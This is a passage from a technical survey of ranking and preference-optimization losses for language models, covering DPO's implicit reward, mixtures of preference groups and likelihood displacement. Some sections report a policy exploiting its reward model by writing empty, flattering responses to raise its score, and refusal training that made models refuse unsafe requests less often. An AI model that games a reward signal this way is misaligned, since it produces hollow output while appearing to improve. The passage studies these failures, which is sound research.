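| Poor | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.14 | 0 |

The normalizer is 0.20e² + 0.50e + 0.30 = 3.14, and its logarithm is 1.14. Each log-ratio is therefore 1.14 below the true reward, but the differences between log-ratios equal the differences between the true rewards. A smaller β gives the reward more weight. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives the good output a probability of 0.73 and the poor one 0.02.

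Rafailov and colleagues call the scaled log-ratio in DPO an implicit reward and prove that using it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Under mild assumptions, subtracting the right constant for each prompt turns any reward function into a scaled log-ratio. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the same derivation for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise.

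The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but not that they produce the same model from a limited dataset. DPO trains only on the stored pairs, while reinforcement learning also uses the reward model's scores for new outputs, and the pairs don't determine whether those scores are right.

### What the ideal policy looks like

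Chen and colleagues use the same algebra to work out how far the ideal policy departs from the reference model. If a share p of people prefer y⁺, then

π*(y⁺ | x)/π*(y⁻ | x) = π_ref(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

In the earlier pair, the reference model gave the preferred response a log-probability of −14 and the rejected one −10, so the rejected response starts out e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. If 80% of people choose the preferred response, p/(1 − p) is 4. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the preferred response's odds against the rejected one by 4, and the rejected response is still about 14 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the preferred response becomes about 19,000 times as likely as the rejected one.

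Even after perfect training, a model can assign the worse response in a pair a higher probability than the better one if β is large and the reference model strongly favored the worse response.

### Longer rankings and single responses

The normalizer also cancels in the Plackett–Luce model, as Wu, Qian and colleagues point out. Writing g for the implicit reward, step 3 of the derivation gives

exp(r(x, y)) = Z(x)^β × exp(g(x, y))

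At each stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking, every exp(r) in the choice probability contains the same factor Z(x)^β, so the factor cancels. Because it cancels separately at each stage, it still does so as the set of remaining responses shrinks. In the example with three outputs, the probability of choosing the good output first is 0.67 with either the rewards 2, 1 and 0 or the log-ratios 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14.

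The normalizer doesn't cancel when there is only one response. *GIFT* (2025), which combines DPO with reinforcement learning, gives this as the reason DPO can't learn from individually rated responses. It may also help explain why the pointwise losses did worst in *LiPO*, since they matched each log-ratio directly to a label without allowing for an unknown constant that differs between prompts.

The β log Z(x) term also doesn't cancel when a method divides each log-ratio by the response's length. For candidates of 20 and 8 tokens, the term becomes β log Z(x)/20 for one and β log Z(x)/8 for the other. Length-normalized DPO therefore keeps the form of the DPO loss but loses the justification that relied on this cancellation, so the support for it comes from experiments.

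### Four ways to combine them

A developer who has human comparisons can still choose whether to train a reward model, and what to do with it:

| Use of the reward model | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Label candidates for a ranking loss | The labels are computed once, and candidates can come from any source | The labels cover only the stored candidates |
| Give rewards during reinforcement learning | The policy learns from its current outputs, on any prompt | Training is slow, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors |
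| Choose among several outputs at inference | The policy needs no further training | Each answer requires several generations |
| No reward model | Training has fewer stages and fewer models | The policy learns only from responses that people compared |

Yuan and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of the first three approaches, since all started from Alpaca and were graded by the same reward model. Using the reward model to choose the best of four Alpaca responses gave an average reward of −0.97, close to the earlier results for PPO (−1.03) and RRHF (−1.03 or −0.96). Choosing among four outputs needs no training but takes about four times as much computation for every answer, so it suits a system with few users or one that changes often. A ranking loss requires generating several outputs only during training.

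Labeling for a ranking loss also requires less of the reward model, because only the order of its scores has to be right. The labeler doesn't have to be a trained reward model, either. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that generates grading criteria from just 70 preference pairs. A general Qwen3-8B model using these criteria scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a test of reward models, compared with 78.20% for a specialized reward model of the same size.

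Reinforcement learning is attractive mainly because the reward model can score outputs that no person has seen. *GIFT* adds that this score is continuous, whereas a ranking gives only a winner and a loser. But the policy may find bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. Yuan and colleagues saw this when they had the policy generate new responses every 32 training steps and the reward model label them. The average reward rose to 0.34, but the responses became friendly and empty, with repeated thanks and offers of further help. Their perplexity under a separate language model rose from about 15 to 64. Adding a KL penalty brought the perplexity down to 20, and the reward of −0.86 was still better than that of PPO or ordinary RRHF. But the penalty requires a reference model and another setting to tune, which RRHF was designed to avoid.

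DPO on human comparisons uses no reward model. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's summaries to those of a PPO-trained model 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% or 54% of the time, depending on whether its instructions mentioned conciseness. The experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, showed that the simpler method could compete with PPO.

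Many developers who use DPO still rely on a reward model or an AI judge to choose the preferred and rejected responses, as the TeleChat and LLM-jp developers did. Their method belongs in the first row of the table, even though the DPO loss contains no separate reward.

### Whether the policy is a good reward model

Rafailov and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that a language model is "secretly a reward model". In one sense this is true of every policy. If r is defined as β log(π/π_ref), then π_ref exp(r/β) equals π, and the normalizer is 1. Any policy is therefore the ideal policy for its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows formally. This holds for bad policies too, so we can't conclude from it that the reward agrees with people.

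Researchers can use an implicit reward to study how two models differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference in log-probability between the Gemma and Llama base models as an implicit reward. The words with the highest and lowest implicit rewards show a split between agency and communion that also appears in explicit reward models. The raw difference was unreliable because very rare tokens can have extreme ratios, so the researchers gave more weight to probable tokens.

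RRHF training made a policy's scores better at predicting human preferences. On the human-labeled pairs mentioned earlier, the trained policy scored the preferred response higher 61.75% of the time, compared with about 45% for untrained policies and 68.49% for the reward model used in training. Training therefore closed about 70% of the gap between untrained policies and the reward model. Yuan and colleagues note that the policy could hardly have done better than the reward model, because the policy was not trained on the human labels behind the reward model.

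The PPO-trained policy stayed near the untrained level, even though its own responses received the same average reward as RRHF's. A model can evidently learn to write responses that a reward model scores highly without learning to rank responses from other sources. But this test used the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The DPO derivation concerns the log-ratio, and testing with that might have given a different result for PPO.

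Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss. The implicit models used the log-ratio. These are the shares of pairs that each kind ordered correctly, averaged over the six models:

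| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

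The explicit models were clearly better at judging chat responses after training on chat. They also applied what they had learned about mathematics to another benchmark, where the implicit models did little better than chance. In the third row, however, the implicit models did better by about ten points on an unfamiliar subject. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this. In the last row, neither kind of model learned anything useful.

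### Why the implicit models fall behind

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how training changes each score. An explicit model's score depends on the hidden representation of the whole response. Responses with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the reward of one also raises the reward of the other. An implicit model's score depends on the probability of each token. Different wordings share a fixed total probability at any point in a text, so training on one can lower the score of another.

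They demonstrated this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. All the preferred responses expressed agreement and all the rejected ones disagreement, with four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model learned to order the original responses perfectly. When the responses were reworded, the explicit models still ordered every pair correctly, while the implicit models got about 2% right. That is far worse than guessing, so the training had taught them to rank unfamiliar wordings of disagreement above unfamiliar wordings of agreement.

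A simplified case shows why an implicit model may fail to generalize. Suppose that every response is a single token and that training changes only the output layer. Training on a comparison between "yes" and "no" then changes only the weights that produce the scores of those two tokens. The difference in log-probability between "certainly" and "never" stays the same, so the model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%. An explicit model can rank "certainly" above "never" if "certainly" has a representation similar to that of "yes". Real training also changes the hidden representations, but the experiments showed the same pattern without this simplification.

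An implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, implicit models based on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia distinguished them with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but failed to generate any correct routes. Explicit models reached 98.0% accuracy. These results are evidence against an older explanation, that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to write good responses while explicit models only have to recognize them.

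A policy can give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one without making correct responses more than e^(δ/β) times as likely as before. If δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. After such an increase, a policy that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct response would still almost never write one.

Razin and colleagues ruled out two other causes of the gap. It remained when explicit reward models scored the representations of all tokens instead of only the last, and when implicit reward models used no reference model.

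### Evidence since 2025

Later work also finds weak implicit rewards, though with looser controls. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, a DPO-trained model based on Llama 3.1, averaged 55.38 on *RMGAP*'s main measure. An explicit reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.66, and a newer one based on Qwen3 8B reached 69.97. These models were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't come only from whether the reward is implicit or explicit. *RMGAP* also sums the log-ratio over all tokens without adjusting for length, which could affect the result.

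*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a further weakness in using implicit rewards to grade the steps of an answer. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so one can calculate it for any part of a response and seemingly get feedback on each step without having to label it. But the training labels mark only whether the whole response is correct, so a model can learn the right total without learning to divide it correctly among the steps.

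For a developer who needs labels for new candidates, this evidence favors a separate explicit reward model, at least when the candidates resemble the training data in subject but not in wording. Razin and colleagues measured how well models rank responses, and a policy trained with DPO may still generate good text even if its probabilities rank other texts badly. They suggest that reliance on particular tokens could be one reason RLHF sometimes outperforms DPO. They also found that explicit models put larger gaps between the rewards of different responses, which earlier work had linked to faster reinforcement learning.

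### When people disagree

Both explicit and implicit reward models normally give each response one score, as if everyone had the same preferences apart from random variation. Suppose people fall into three equal groups. One group ranks three responses A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, as it would if people were indifferent, even though everyone has a clear favorite.

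Even where one score can describe the majority's preferences, training can nearly eliminate the responses a minority prefers. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both the same probability, Chen and colleagues' formula puts the ideal policy's odds of producing the majority's choice at (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that choice is 58 times as likely as the other, so less than 2% of the policy's outputs would be the response that 40% of people prefer.

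A mixture of Plackett–Luce models gives each group its own scores. With k groups, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + … + α_kP_k(ranking)

Here α_c is group c's share of the rankings, and P_c is a Plackett–Luce model with that group's scores. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits such a mixture without knowing who belongs to which group. It alternates between estimating the probability that each ranking came from each group and training each group's model mainly on the rankings that probably came from that group. The scores are DPO log-ratios, and each group has its own small set of added weights on a shared language model.

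Short rankings may not contain enough information to find the groups. Suppose half of people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. A population split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same data if each person ranked only two or three of the responses. Only full rankings of all four show whether the people who put A first also prefer C to D. In general, a mixture of k groups can be ambiguous whenever the rankings have fewer than 2k responses. Pairwise comparisons can therefore fail to identify even two groups, unless the data also show which comparisons came from the same person.

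Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them below the original ones, in no particular order. They prove that the groups become identifiable with enough extra responses. But the proof covers rankings in which any response could rank first, while their procedure always puts the generated ones last. No person has judged the extra responses, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

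The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B and two datasets. In a selection from UltraFeedback, the "groups" were four criteria that ranked the same responses differently, such as helpfulness and honesty. In Persona, they were 12 demographic profiles, with only pairwise comparisons. The table shows how often each method found the right group and how often it ordered a pair of responses correctly:

| Method | UltraFeedback: group | UltraFeedback: order | Persona: group | Persona: order |
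|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 58.2% | – | 57.7% |
| LiPO | – | 63.3% | – | 57.1% |
| Three mixtures of Bradley–Terry models | 26.6–27.2% | 57.7–60.6% | 18.3–19.6% | 49.6–53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

On UltraFeedback, the Bradley–Terry mixtures did hardly better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four equal groups. Replacing MoPLEx's mixture with a single Plackett–Luce model reduced its accuracy on the order of pairs from 75.0% to 65.5%. Keeping the mixture but splitting the rankings into pairs reduced it only to 71.6%, so modeling the groups separately mattered more than using the Plackett–Luce likelihood. However, LiPO was more accurate than MoPLEx on truthfulness (74.5% against 70.5%).

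The comparison with single models may make MoPLEx look better than it is. MoPLEx assigns each test ranking to a group partly based on that ranking, so it uses some information about the answer that DPO and LiPO don't have. A deployed system would have to infer a new user's group from something else, such as earlier choices.

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) avoid identifying the user's group by offering several responses and letting the user choose. They prove that a suitable policy can generate n independent responses such that, with probability at least n/(n + 1), a random user likes one of them at least as much as any competing model's single response. This guarantee is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 80% for four. No method can guarantee more in general, and the result also holds for mixtures of Plackett–Luce preferences.

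To achieve this, the policy has to keep producing responses that appeal to different people. The ideal DPO policy in the 60–40 example would fail, because four samples from it would include the minority's preferred response only about 7% of the time. Cai and Zheng instead train the policy in a game among n + 1 copies of itself, where a copy wins when users prefer its response to all n of the others. A response that most people like wins less often when other copies also produce it, so a response that a minority prefers can also win.

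## Keeping the model a good generator while it learns to rank

A ranking loss depends only on how candidates score relative to each other, so training can lower it by making every candidate less likely, as long as the worse ones fall further. This can ruin a model that has to write text as well as score it.

### How the loss can improve while the good output becomes less likely

Suppose that DPO with β = 0.1 trains on one pair, and that the reference model is the policy's starting point. At first, the preferred output has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. Both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is 0.69. Later the log-probabilities are −30 and −50. The log-ratios are then −10 and −28, the preferred output leads by 18, and the loss is

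log(1 + e^(−0.1 × 18)) = 0.15

The loss has fallen by more than three-quarters, but the preferred output is about 22,000 times less likely than before. Much better outcomes have exactly the same loss:

| | Preferred output | Rejected output | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −22 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −30 | −50 | 0.15 |
| Only the rejected output falls | −20 | −40 | 0.15 |
| The preferred output rises | −11 | −31 | 0.15 |

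*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected output's probability to zero minimizes the loss regardless of the preferred output's probability. A logarithm also changes more when a probability falls than when it rises by the same amount. A fall from 0.02 to 0.001 changes the logarithm by 3.0, while an equal rise, to 0.039, changes it by only 0.67.

Every training step does push the preferred output up. It falls only when the push against the rejected output, which changes the same parameters, outweighs this. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step, the log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to

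preferred: g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With g⁺ = (2, 1) and g⁻ = (3, 1), the preferred output changes by 5 − 7 = −2 and the rejected one by 7 − 10 = −3. Both fall, but the preferred output's lead grows by 1. If the two gradients were orthogonal, g⁺·g⁻ would be zero and the preferred output would rise.

### Terms that hold the model in place

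The usual remedies differ mainly in which outputs they cover (the formulas leave out the input x):

| Remedy | Formula | Outputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the reference output (BRIO, SLiC) | −log π(y*), added to the loss | The reference output |
| Cross-entropy on the best candidate (RRHF) | −log π(y_best), added to the loss | The best candidate |
| KL penalty along the reference output (SLiC) | Sum over positions of KL(π, π_ref), added to the loss | Next-token probabilities at each position of the reference output |
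| KL penalty in reinforcement learning | −β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), added to the reward | Outputs that the policy samples during training |
| Reference model inside the score (DPO) | β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), used as the score | The candidates, and only through differences between them |

In the DPO example, adding cross-entropy on the preferred output with a weight of 0.1 makes the total loss 2.69 at the start. The loss rises to 3.15 if the log-probabilities of both outputs fall, and drops to 1.25 if the preferred output's log-probability rises to −11. Any weight above 0.054 would make the loss rise in the first, harmful case.

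When a model already writes well, cross-entropy keeps pulling it toward one text throughout training, while a KL penalty starts at zero and grows as the model moves away from its starting point in any direction.

DPO's reference model resembles a KL penalty but is a much weaker safeguard. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss follows from two different objectives. The standard one has a KL penalty over all possible outputs, while the other has a penalty that covers only the responses in the training data. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore doesn't determine which of the two is being optimized.

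The second objective can make the model much less likely to produce the training responses. Its penalty for each training response is π log(π/π_ref), which is lowest when π is π_ref/e, not when π equals π_ref. At the optimum, each training response therefore has at most 37% of its original probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet because the data usually contain only two responses to each prompt.

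### How strongly to weight the ranking loss

Liu and colleagues follow Edunov and colleagues in adding the two losses together:

L = cross-entropy + γ × ranking loss

They varied the weight γ on CNN/DailyMail:

| γ | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 |

Higher weights also made training faster, and the model reached its best score in less than one pass through the data. But at a weight of 1,000, ROUGE-1 fell by almost a point. With the ranking loss alone, the model could no longer generate usable summaries.

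Yuan and colleagues got the opposite result with RRHF. They set the weight of both losses to 1 and report that ranking weights of 10 and 100 did worse in preliminary tests, but they give no figures for those tests.

The ranking weights in RRHF and BRIO aren't on the same scale, because the two papers adjust scores for length differently. Suppose a 20-token candidate is the better one in two pairs that the model ranks wrongly. RRHF divides scores by length, so its ranking loss pushes up each of the candidate's tokens with a weight of 2/20 = 0.1. BRIO divides by an adjustable power of length. If that power were 2, the weight would be only 2/400 = 0.005. Cross-entropy, which both papers write as a sum over tokens, pushes up each token of its target with a weight of 1. Multiplying the ranking loss by γ = 100 would therefore make its push on each token ten times as strong as cross-entropy's in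 RRHF, but only half as strong in BRIO with a power of 2.

RRHF and BRIO also use different cross-entropy targets. RRHF uses the best candidate, so its cross-entropy term already raises the probability of the output that the ranking loss puts first. BRIO uses the human-written reference, which is not among the candidates, so the model learns which candidate is best only from the ranking loss. A high weight on the ranking loss is therefore probably more useful in BRIO than in RRHF.

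Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC hardly needed a regularizer (an added term that limits how far the model changes). The combined ROUGE score rose by 3.48% over the fine-tuned model without one, 4.06% with cross-entropy and 4.09% with the KL penalty. About 85% of the best gain therefore remained with the ranking loss alone. (On Reddit posts, the table gives identical scores for the KL penalty and no regularizer, so either the penalty had no effect there or the table contains an error.)

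It is unclear why SLiC's model still worked as a generator while BRIO's did not. Both methods use hinge losses with margins, but they differ in the score, the learning rate and the length of training. Any of these differences could affect how far the overall level of the scores drifts, but neither paper tests which one matters.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the choice of starting checkpoint made a larger difference than the choice of regularizer. They gained 4.93% when they started ranking from the fine-tuning checkpoint with the best perplexity, compared with 3.96% from the one with the best ROUGE score.

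### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

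Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, long responses, multiple training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested the simplest possible case. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

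| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "yes", with a leading space |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "yes", with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
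| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly moved to other spellings of the preferred answer, which is harmless, but when they had similar meanings, it often moved to the opposite of the preferred answer. The same happened with IPO and with base models that had no SFT stage, so neither DPO's logistic loss nor SFT can be the sole cause.

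A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a vector, and a token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the hidden representation of the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden representation toward the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's. Suppose, as an invented example, that the vectors have two entries, one for negation and one for mildness:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit |
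|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (3, 1) | −2 |
| Never (rejected) | (4, 0) | −4 |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | +4 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), which points toward less negation and more mildness. Moving the representation that way gives "No" the required lead over "Never", but "Yes" gains most of all. The two answers share the important feature, negation, so it nearly cancels out of the comparison, and what remains points the wrong way. (Real training also changes the tokens' vectors.)

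For longer responses, Razin and colleagues' analysis adds the similarity of the hidden representations. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden representations at every position in the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

This score has the same form as the earlier expression for the change in the preferred output's log-probability, but with the sign reversed and hidden representations in place of gradients. A higher score should therefore mean a larger fall in that log-probability.

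They tested this prediction by training models with DPO on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, medium and high scores. For each model, ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred responses fell. That probability fell sharply in the highest-scoring sets and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden representations, did not predict the falls.

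### When refusal training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model generate two responses to each prompt, and labeled refusals as preferred over answers. When both responses were refusals or both were answers, a reward model chose the preferred one. Both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so in most pairs one refusal was preferred to another, as with "No" over "Never".

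On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The data contained nothing about being more helpful, so the drop was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a cross-entropy term also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less. The pairs kept by the filter tended to contain one refusal and one answer, so a developer could get some of the benefit by removing pairs with two refusals or two answers.

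However, filtering discards most of the data. Results were similar when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and introduces examples in a planned order. On Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than both DPO with added cross-entropy and DPOP, a DPO variant that penalizes falls in the preferred response's probability.

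### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, because DPO has improved many chat models.

Sometimes a preferred response should become less likely. In the earlier example with three outputs, the ideal policy lowered the fair output's probability from 0.50 to 0.43 because the good output's probability needed to rise. That drop is still correct if the training data compare only the fair output with the poor one, which makes the fair output the preferred response.

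*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that DPO raises a response's probability when the response is more likely to win its comparisons than the model's scores imply. If the scores imply that a response wins 90% of the time but people choose it only 70% of the time, the loss lowers its probability.

The probability of an exact wording is also a poor guide to what a model will generate. A 200-token answer can become thousands of times less likely because a paraphrase has become more likely. For the same reason, the fall in the probability of "Yes" was harmless when "yes" gained probability. A fall alone therefore doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

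These arguments are weakest when the preferred and rejected responses are nearly alike and all the good responses share one property, as with refusals. They also don't justify letting probabilities fall without limit, because the outputs that gain probability may be poor.

### DPO-Shift and its trade-off

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the push against the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

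L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − fβ log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

With the gradients from the earlier example, (2, 1) and (3, 1), one small step has these effects:

| f | Preferred response | Rejected response | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −2.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |

A smaller f protects the preferred response's probability but weakens the ranking. At f = 0.5, the rejected response gains more than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues prove that, for both the preferred response's probability and the ranking, the difference from one step of DPO is proportional to 1 − f. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, the sign of this effect was favorable to the preferred response's probability in 71.4% of test pairs and unfavorable to the ranking in 81.7%.

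They then compared the trained models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores answers from 1 to 10:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

Low values of f clearly did worse than DPO. Values near 1 helped Llama in some cases, but no fixed value beat DPO for Qwen. Raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave Qwen its best score (7.04), while Llama scored 6.52. The scores have no error margins and don't follow a smooth pattern, so the evidence that quality improved is weak.

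DPO-Shift greatly reduced displacement. At f = 0.95, Llama's perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. When f was instead raised to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

### Remedies that respond to the model's current probabilities

DPO-Shift uses the same f for every pair at a given step. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that pushing a rejected response down does most harm once it is already very unlikely. Suppose that the next token has four options, and a step of size 1 pushes down one of them:

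| Option | Before | After pushing down the least likely | After pushing down the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down the least likely option frees almost no probability, but it raises the first option's logit by 0.80 and the second's by only 0.15. As a result, the first option gains probability and all the others lose it. Mouiche and Bahi call this the squeezing effect, following Ren and Sutherland. When contexts are similar, the effect can spread to the preferred response.

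Their method, Gate-DPO, replaces the constant f with a number g that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

g = σ(50 × (p − 0.10))

Here p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If the rejected output in the first example has 20 tokens, p falls from 0.33 to 0.08 as its log-probability goes from −22 to −50, and g falls from nearly 1 to 0.29. The loss then keeps training the model on this pair. At the same point, it pushes the preferred output up almost four times as hard as DPO does, and pushes the rejected one down about as hard as DPO does.

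Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, a small language model, with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows changes in log-probability from the SFT model:

| Method | Preferred responses | Lead over rejected responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | 14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
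| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | 7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | 8.48 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards toward fixed targets. Both Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO reversed the fall, but with a smaller lead. DPO-Shift barely helped here, though it helped more in its own paper. The difference may be that this training made five or six passes through the data instead of one.

Displacement varied greatly between models. With DPO on the same dialogue data, preferred responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5 7B but only 0.06 for the original LLaMA 7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 for LLaMA. The evidence that Gate-DPO produces better text is weak, since its win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% over ungated methods come from AI judgments on only 30 prompts.

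Pipano and colleagues change the score instead. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides each log-ratio by the ratio itself, so the score of a response changes much faster once it has become less likely. In DPO with β = 0.01, a log-ratio of −4 gives a score of −0.04, while in SquaredPO it gives −2.2. A small fall in the rejected response is then enough to satisfy the loss, and any fall in the preferred response is costly. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's:

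| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but neither method improved much on the original model. Stopping DPO after one pass gave an equally good result. SquaredPO still made preferred responses less likely, though by less than DPO did.

Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two responses in each pair constant, so any probability the rejected response loses should go to the preferred one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead changes how training searches for an update, favoring small parameter changes that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It also links displacement to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference.

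A cross-entropy term on a good output is the simplest safeguard. It needs no second model, it has worked in several settings, and its weight is easy to adjust. If the two responses in most pairs are similar, fixing the data is likely to help more.

### Symptoms to watch for

- **Falling log-probability of preferred outputs.** The loss and the lead can improve throughout, so it is best to record the preferred and rejected outputs separately. An early fall is a useful warning. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.6% of the preferred responses that fell during the first pass kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.
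- **Rising perplexity.** The trained model's perplexity on preferred text measures displacement per token. A separate model's perplexity on newly generated text measures how unusual the writing has become. RRHF raised the latter from 20.8 to 67.1 for LLaMA, even though the average reward improved. For Alpaca, which had already learned to follow instructions, it only rose from 14.3 to 14.8.
- **Repetition.** SimPO without length normalization produced long, repetitive text, but SLiC made repetition rarer. The starting model's rate is therefore the right comparison.

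None of these measurements shows which outputs gained the lost probability. To find out, a developer has to sample from the model and read the results, or count a specific behavior such as refusals.

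## Ranking within online reinforcement learning

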